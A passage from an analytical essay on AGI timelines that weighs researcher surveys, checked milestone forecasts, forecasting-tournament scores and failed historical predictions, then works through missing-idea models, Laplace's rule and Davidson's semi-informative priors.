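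If the order of the questions is responsible, we still don't know which date to believe. Thinking about hard cases first could correct a careless answer or push a good one too late. AI Impacts could learn more by asking half of its HLMI respondents to name the last task that machines will master, and to date it, before they answer the HLMI question. If their HLMI answers moved from the 2040s to the 2090s, the earlier date would probably be the careless one.

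*Thousands of AI Authors* also derived a third date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered, much as Hanson had. The middle projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL in the same survey.

Researchers give even earlier dates when the definition of AGI is easier to meet. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, for a total of 66%. In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The survey is small, but because 66% and 52.4% add up to 118%, at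 least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough and that it already existed or would within five years.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same. The HLMI date moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, then by 18 years over the next two and a half years. Researchers in 2024 evidently thought that their colleagues in 2022 had put the date much too late, although they may be wrong too.

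### Milestones that have come due

Respondents also predict when AI will reach narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The mathematics forecasts below come from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and the others come from the 2016 survey.

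| Milestone | Survey | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Late |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Probably reached by 2026 |
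| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Probably reached in 2026 |

The outcomes are approximate, since nobody has run most of the tests exactly as the survey words them. The most striking result is in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis survives peer review, a milestone that researchers thought was 27 years away took about three. However, he developed the proof with Claude, so people can reasonably disagree about how much of the work counts as the AI's. OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem in September 2026. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that mathematicians working independently also claimed credit, but had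 relied on advanced models themselves.

Judging researchers only by the milestones AI has reached overstates their caution, because a forecast for 2050 can turn out to be too cautious at any time but can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2050. Forecasts with early dates are a better sample because they could already have failed in either direction, and on those the researchers of 2016 look too optimistic. When later respondents dated 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, they gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. They also gave later dates for truck driving, retail sales and surgery, and an earlier one for AI research.

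So researchers expected too much of robots and too little of mathematical reasoning. Moravec's paradox predicts the first mistake, but a researcher who knew about it in 2016 could not have inferred from it that a language model would be doing research mathematics ten years later. The two mistakes also don't cancel out. A forecast that was 24 years too late and one that was 24 years too early have an average error of zero, but neither was useful.

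### Forecasting panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

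Participants had also stated probabilities, which FRI could score. A common method is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts had given a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, which scores 0.84. The superforecasters had given it 2.3%, which scores 0.95. A single surprise can happen to a good forecaster, but the same thing happened on other tests. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

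Professional forecasters had already made a similar mistake. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

FRI now surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking their beliefs in numbers, which will eventually make the forecasts easy to score. Most can't be scored yet because they concern future dates, such as the forecast, reported by Portfolio, that generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. In 2026, FRI said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a June 2026 report, the panel's forecast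 for AGI was 2050, if it arrives this century. FRI's definition of AGI is demanding, but if the panel has been too cautious about benchmarks, it could be too cautious about AGI too.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have made the opposite mistake. The scenario *AI 2027* included predictions for 2025, which its writers later graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* marked as correct the prediction that AI assistants able to order food would appear by mid-2025 but struggle to attract many users. It also found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said AI wrote a little over 80% of the code it merged, and Anthropic probably uses AI for programming more than almost any other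 company. These forecasts were still much closer than those of people who expected very little to change, but a proportionally similar error in a forecast of AGI could amount to many years.

### Old predictions of AGI

Researchers were predicting machines as capable as people before they began surveying each other about them. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years, in effect a forecast of FAOL by 1985. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although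 he later disputed the quotation.

Simon and Minsky were better placed than almost anyone to judge, and they had reason to be optimistic because programs had begun to prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems within a few years of the first attempts. Both men assumed the rest of intelligence would be about as hard as the parts they had started with.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, made a narrower prediction in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026 with radiologists still in demand. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since his prediction. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said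 he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He has a point, since software now reads some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also decide which scan to order, combine it with the patient's history, talk to other doctors, and take responsibility for the result. His mistake gives some support to the respondents who put FAOL later than HLMI. A researcher who thinks about an occupation's central task can easily leave out the rest of the job, which machines would also have to do under the survey's definition.

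These examples are famous because they failed, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made by experts and non-experts since 1950, and reduced each to a single date. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. The experts' predictions were spread out much like the non-experts', and recent predictions resembled old ones that had already failed.

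Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study found that expertise made little visible difference to what people predicted. It could not show whether experts were more accurate than the public, because most of the 95 dates it examined were still in the future. But the experts disagreed with one another by decades, so most of them must be badly wrong whichever date is right. News reports have overstated the study's result. Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites the philosopher Émile Torres for the claim that the study found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's.

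The sample has other weaknesses. The predictions come from books, articles and interviews, and people are more likely to publish a prediction if its date is striking. Many of the statements were vague, so Armstrong and Sotala had to decide what date each person meant. They also grouped everyone with relevant expertise, and the average could hide a few well-informed people.

Non-experts today still give dates in the same general range, or earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of people who work in national security, whose median best guess for AGI was 2032. They may have been using a definition that is easier to meet than HLMI's, and they may have taken their dates from the heads of AI companies.

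### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgment, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters whose snap decisions were usually right. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that present signs reliably indicate what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Experienced nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or predict distant political events usually can't, however confident they feel.

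Researchers who train large models partly meet the conditions for learning to forecast short-term milestones. Performance on many tests improves fairly smoothly with computation, so there are patterns to learn. They also get quick feedback, often finding out within weeks whether a new training method worked as they expected. But the patterns sometimes break, as they did when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and most people who answer the AI Impacts surveys don't train the largest models. Few respondents write down their predictions and check them later, so even those who get the feedback may not learn much about forecasting from it.

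No one has seen a field reach AGI, so researchers can't have learned which signs appear ten years beforehand. They also get little feedback on their forecasts, since a researcher who gave a date in 1996 may have retired without finding out whether it was right. If researchers have good intuitions about when AGI will arrive, those intuitions must come from something other than experience with it.

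Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and may not notice when a task falls outside their skill. Karpathy's feeling that AGI is a decade away, for instance, may seem as trustworthy to him as his sense of whether a piece of engineering will work.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Most respondents to the AAAI survey were academics. People at the companies tend to expect faster progress, so the published dates are probably later than the average opinion in the profession.

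Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar difference in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would make its own progress explosive. There are at least three possible reasons. Company researchers see models before the public does. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to bring it about. Once there, they may own shares that will be worth more if investors agree with them.

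In principle, data could distinguish these explanations. If company researchers know more, they should predict the next year's results better than academics do. If the companies attract people who were already optimistic, those people's views should differ from other people's before they are hired. If money influences what company researchers say, their public statements should be more optimistic than their anonymous survey answers. Nobody seems to have collected such data on a useful scale.

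The head of an AI company has the most obvious interest in forecasting that AGI is near, since a company that seems three years from AGI can raise far more money than one that seems thirty years away. The company has usually spent the money by the time the forecast fails. Academics have a weaker interest in the opposite forecast. A university researcher who can't afford to train a large model has some reason to hope that scale is not enough, because otherwise much of the important work will happen outside universities.

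Some sceptics also have a rival method to promote. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to build AI around models of the physical world, which he says language models lack. Chollet, who designed his tests to expose what ordinary deep learning could not do, co-founded a company that combines deep learning with automatic program-writing. Both held their views long before they had companies, and people naturally work on whatever they think is missing. Either could be right, but a researcher's business plan is not extra evidence for his view of what is missing.

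Almost everyone who knows the field well has a stake in it, so discounting every interested party would leave few informed forecasters. It is better to give more weight to people whose statements go against their own interests. A company head who publicly moves his forecast later is more credible than one who keeps predicting general intelligence in three years. A sceptic who announces that a result has surprised him also deserves more weight.

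### From milestones to AGI

Even if researchers became very good at dating milestones, we should trust their date for AGI only if they used the same knowledge for both, and the surveys suggest that most don't. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved the dates of 32 tasks earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later, while they moved HLMI earlier by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Most of the tasks had been less than a decade or so away, so their dates had less room to move. But HLMI and FAOL also moved far more than a typical task in proportion, each by about a third of the original wait. Respondents don't seem to have based their dates for AGI on their dates for the milestones.

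When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about the long-term risks of AI. People who worry more about these risks often expect AGI sooner, though not always. We therefore can't use the short-term results to settle the long-term disagreement.

The number of milestones in a survey can also give a misleading impression of how much evidence there is. If AI as a whole progresses faster than expected, many milestones arrive early together, so a forecaster who gets ten of them right may really have made one good guess about the general pace. Statisticians estimate the number of independent forecasts that $n$ related ones are worth as

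$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, they would be worth about two independent forecasts. At 0.1 they would be worth about eight.

Before their track record could justify trusting them about AGI, the same forecasters would have to state probabilities in advance for achievements of increasing breadth, from a single test to a whole occupation, and for periods from one year to at least ten. Someone else would have to decide in advance what counted as success and publish the failures along with the successes. The forecasters would also have to beat a simple method, such as continuing the current trend, because otherwise anyone could do as well by using that method. Most importantly, the people who did best over one or two years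 would also have to do best over ten, and those who did best on single tasks would also have to do best on occupations.

Even that record would not test forecasts of AGI itself, since every achievement in it would be narrower. But someone who correctly predicted, ten years ahead, which occupations machines could take over would have shown an understanding of how abilities fit together, which is much of what forecasting AGI requires. AI Impacts has already collected some forecasts of this kind. Respondents to its 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053.

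## How confident a timeline can be without a model of the target

Until forecasts like these can be checked, anyone who wants a date for AGI has to produce one while knowing little about what AGI requires. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, after fifty failures, and just before the roll that succeeds. The roller knows in advance that the last forecast will be far too long but can't prevent it. The commenter saw nothing wrong with this, since that is how uncertainty works. In this example, Yudkowsky's preferred forecast, that success could come tomorrow or much later, is correct throughout.

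A second reader pointed out that a 1 is more likely than not to appear within 14 rolls. The average wait is longer because a few runs are very long. The same reader fairly objected that people can learn by studying AI but not by studying a die. A failed roll brings the roller no closer to a 1, but researchers who find a missing idea have one fewer to find. Nobody knows how much closer that brings AGI, because nobody knows how many ideas were missing.

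### An unknown number of missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen's model, in which researchers find the missing ideas one after another, shows how much this matters. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that AGI needs $K$ ideas and that each takes three years to find on average. The search has no memory, so a long wait for an idea doesn't mean that it is about to arrive. If $T$ is the total wait, its average is

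$$E[T] = 3 \times E[K]$$

where $E$ stands for the average value. If exactly four ideas are missing, the average wait is 12 years. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one, runs from about 5 to 20 years.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know how many ideas are missing, and thinks each new idea has a one in four chance of being the last one needed. This is a geometric distribution,

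$$P(K = k) = \tfrac{1}{4} \left( \tfrac{3}{4} \right)^{k-1}$$

and it amounts to rolling a four-sided die every time an idea arrives. The average number of missing ideas is still four and the average wait is still 12 years, but the 80% interval now runs from 1.3 to 28 years. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which every number from one to ten is equally likely.

| Missing ideas | Average wait | 80% interval | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | After more than 25 years |
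|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 12 years | 5 to 20 years | 0.5% | 43% | 3% |
| Unknown, geometric, average 4 | 12 years | 1.3 to 28 years | 15% | 57% | 12% |
| Unknown, 1 to 10 equally likely | 16.5 years | 3 to 32 years | 7% | 33% | 22% |

Comparing the first two rows shows that not knowing the number makes AGI within two years about thirty times as likely and a wait of more than 25 years about four times as likely. People tend to mention whichever effect fits the timeline they expect, but both come from not knowing the number.

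With the geometric distribution, finding another idea without reaching AGI doesn't change the forecast. If the field made a real breakthrough every three years for thirty years without reaching AGI, a forecaster would be right to say after each one that AGI was 12 years away on average. Platt made fun of such forecasters with his half-joking rule that strong AI is always thirty years off, but in this model they would be reasoning correctly.

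If every number from one to ten is equally likely, progress does shorten the expected wait. At the start, the expected number of missing ideas is 5.5. Once researchers have found three without reaching AGI, the total must be between four and ten, so between one and seven remain, with an average of four. The expected wait has fallen from 16.5 years to 12, but finding three ideas takes nine years on average, so the expected date is now 4.5 years later. This shift is consistent with the original forecast, which included a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by the third idea. Ruling out those early arrivals raised the average.

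Progress can even lengthen the expected wait for AGI. Someone might think it equally likely that current methods are nearly sufficient, with two ideas missing, or the wrong approach altogether, with twenty missing. The expected number is then 11, which would take 33 years at three years per idea. If researchers find two ideas and still don't have AGI, 18 must remain, and the expected wait rises to 54 years.

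Two forecasters can agree about every breakthrough of the past decade, and about how quickly breakthroughs arrive, but draw opposite conclusions from the latest one because they started with different priors. A prior here is the probability a forecaster gave beforehand to each possible number of missing ideas.

### Laplace's rule

A forecaster can avoid counting ideas by using only the number of years in which people have tried to build AGI and failed. The person rolling the die knows how many sides it has. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, considered what to do when the chance of success is constant but unknown. If every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after $n$ failures in a row the probability of at least one success in the next $t$ trials is

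$$P(\text{success within } t) = \frac{t}{n + t + 1}$$

Historians usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a failed trial gives $n = 70$. The chance of AGI in the next year is then 1 in 72, or 1.4%, and the chance in the next ten years is 10 in 81, or 12%. The chance of waiting more than 71 years is 50%. Under this rule, each failure lengthens the forecast because it is evidence that the unknown annual chance of AGI is small. The median remaining wait is always about as long as the time already spent.

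The rule seems to need no assumptions about AI, but it contains several. One is the length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. The first counts the decade as one trial and gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 11 in 21, or 52%, from the same data. Sevilla and Erdil recommend treating time as continuous, which makes the chance of no success in the next $t$ years

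$$\left( 1 + \frac{t}{n} \right)^{-1}$$

after $n$ years without one. For AGI this gives 12.5% in ten years, almost the same as before, so the length of a trial hardly matters after seventy years of failure.

A worse problem is that in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research projects usually take would have given much lower figures. In a later note, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, and gets a 50% chance that it would collapse within a year. Seventy years of failure have since corrected most of the overestimate for AGI, but the rule's figures are still somewhat too high.

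The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a summary of the longer report. He noted that the people who planned the Dartmouth workshop were "gloriously optimistic" themselves. They proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. Davidson replied that he wasn't sure they would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, and that this estimate would have been too high if they had.

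### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a figure based on how long comparable projects have taken. He calls the chance of success in the first year of effort the first-trial probability. If it is 1 in $X$, then in the simplest version of his framework the chance of success within the next $t$ years, after $n$ years of failure, is

$$P(\text{success within } t) = \frac{t}{X + n + t - 1}$$

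Setting $X$ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. A larger $X$ means that AGI seemed harder before anyone had tried to build it. The project has an even chance of succeeding in its first $X - 1$ years.

To choose $X$, Davidson looked at comparable cases. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, but because the list left out failed projects, he settled on a conservative estimate of 1 in 300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare, which suggested a probability below 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170; they had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Finally, he checked what the method would predict for other technologies. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies at once, a first-trial probability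 much above 1 in 100 implies that new ones would arrive more often than seems believable.

He chose 1 in 300 as his central figure, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and described all four arguments as fairly weak. At 1 in 300, the formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026. At 1 in 100 it gives 5.6%, less than half the figure from Laplace's rule.

Davidson also counted trials by effort instead of years. One version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and another as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so these versions fit more trials into each coming year. Starting from 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' time and 15% counting computation. Averaging over the versions, with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson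 estimated 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. His demanding definition of AGI requires programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. By that definition, 2025 ended without AGI, which he had calculated would lower the figure for 2036 to 4.6%.

The calculation helps assess the common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have tried and failed for so long. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade can't have reached that view mainly from the failures. They must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and they need a reason for that. The same failures reduce an optimistic estimate much more, from a first-trial probability of 1 in 10 to 1 in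 80.

### Start dates and other objections

Forecasts from a record of failure also depend on when the record starts. It could start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols, or even in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson's table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, for each of these start dates and for 1945, his date for the first digital computer.

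| First-trial probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1945 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Davidson explains that the last column is misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by how much technology or the economy advanced in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years. With these weights and a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 was 4% or 5%.

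Laplace's rule depends much more heavily on the start date. For the ten years from 2026, it gives a 12% chance if the record starts in 1956, 27% if it starts in 2000, and 40% if it starts in 2012, when deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition. The rule provides no way to choose among these figures. Davidson recommends averaging over several plausible start dates, which makes the answer more stable but requires judging which dates are plausible.

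Another objection is that the framework treats research as a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the framework, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI and called the result useless. The assumption of a constant chance is certainly false, because researchers had built so little by 1957 that AGI was much less likely then than it is now.

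To answer the charge that the mathematics is too simple, Davidson simulated a version in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. Success in the early years became much less likely, but after about fifty years the two versions' yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other. This is because neither version includes any information about how many steps remained in 2020, so the forecaster has to allow that only one did. The simulation is a good defence, but it also shows how much the framework leaves out, since someone with good evidence that five steps remain should give a much lower probability. Davidson acknowledges that the framework excludes evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, which some people consider the most important evidence.

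Sempere suspected that the framework counts the same evidence twice. Forecasters lower the first-trial probability because AGI seems very ambitious. But it may seem so partly because nobody has built it in 65 years, and the formula already counts those years. Davidson thought automating almost all labour would have looked ambitious in 1956 too. He accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make his figures too low.

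One of the academics who reviewed the report was uncomfortable with stating the result as a single probability. We would give a thoroughly tested coin and an unexamined one the same 50% chance of landing heads, but we know far more about the first. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still about 50% for the tested coin, but Laplace's rule raises it to 11 in 12, or 92%, for the unexamined one. A 12% chance of AGI that comes only from a record of failure is like the 50% for the unexamined coin. A forecaster can use it to make a decision today, but should be ready to revise it substantially when new evidence arrives.

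### Combining a trend with a prior

Most forecasters have some evidence beyond the record of failure, such as the trends in computing power and task length, but are unsure how far to trust it. One way to handle this is to give each method a weight and average the probabilities:

$$P = w \, P_{\text{trend}} + (1 - w) \, P_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose an extrapolated trend gives a 70% chance of AGI in ten years and Laplace's rule gives 12%. Weighting them equally gives 41%. Giving Laplace's rule half the weight means assuming an even chance that the trend has no bearing on when AGI arrives. Someone who is 80% sure that the trend leads to AGI should say 58%, and someone who is 20% sure should say 24%.

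The forecaster has to average probabilities for a fixed period, because averaging dates can hide what they believe. If the trend gives 2031 and the prior gives 2097, the midpoint is 2064, which is neither method's estimate.

The weights should also change as evidence comes in. If ten years pass without AGI, an outcome that had a 30% chance under the trend and 88% under the prior, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the trend from 50% to 25%. Shorter-term predictions can change the weights sooner. Suppose someone who trusts the trend gives an 80% chance that AI will be doing a certain kind of month-long work by next year, and someone who distrusts it gives 40%. If the prediction comes true, the weight on the trend rises to two-thirds and the chance of AGI within ten years to 51%. If both had given the prediction the same probability, the result would not have changed the weights.

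Updating the weights can leave a forecaster who started out more optimistic about AGI more pessimistic later, as Davidson showed with a prior that allows for AGI being impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives this a 20% chance and uses Laplace's rule for the other 80%. Seventy years of failure were very unlikely under the rule, so by 2026 the chance that AGI is impossible has risen to 95%, and the chance of AGI within ten years is only 0.7%. With a less optimistic first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the chance that AGI is impossible rises only to 30%, and the ten-year chance is 3.9%.

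### What would justify a narrower forecast

Many priors could express pure ignorance about when AGI will arrive, and they give different forecasts. Someone who knows only that AGI will take between one and a thousand years might treat every year as equally likely, which gives about a 1% chance of AGI within ten years. Someone else with the same knowledge might treat one to ten years, ten to a hundred, and a hundred to a thousand as equally likely, which gives a 33% chance. Ignorance of what AGI requires therefore supports a wide distribution, rather than a forecast of "soon" or "far". A forecaster who wants a narrower distribution needs evidence about the target.

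The most useful evidence would be about how many obstacles remain, and researchers could collect some of it by watching what happens when they overcome one. If each solution exposes a serious weakness that nobody had listed, as happened when chatbots became good enough for people to mind that they didn't learn, the geometric distribution is about right and progress is weak evidence about the date. If the list keeps getting shorter with nothing new added, an upper bound on the number of obstacles becomes believable. A good test would be to list every way researchers expect an AI system to fail at a whole occupation, fix those failures, and then count the failures that nobody had predicted.

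Even if forecasters knew the number of obstacles, they would also need to know how long each one takes. Suppose exactly four obstacles remain, but they might take an average of either a year and a half each or six years each, with equal probability. The 80% interval then runs from about 3 to 33 years, which is wider than when the number of obstacles follows a geometric distribution and the rate is known. A record of obstacles that researchers had named in advance, with the year they overcame each one, would help narrow the interval. For a forecaster who relies on a trend, the corresponding evidence would be a series of correct predictions that AI would take over a particular kind of work once the measured quantity reached a stated level.

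Even if researchers knew both the number of missing ideas and the rate of discovery, the date would remain uncertain, because nobody can predict exactly when a discovery will happen. In the model, with one idea missing and an average of three years to find it, the 80% interval still runs from about four months to seven years. Hassabis has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs and has put it at about 2030, give or take a year. Counting from the end of 2026, the probability of 2029 to 2031 in the model is about a third, whether one idea is missing or two. To be much more confident than that, he would have to know that the remaining breakthroughs were already well under way. Yudkowsky allowed that people inside the leading project might know this, but others would need to see their evidence before they could share that confidence.
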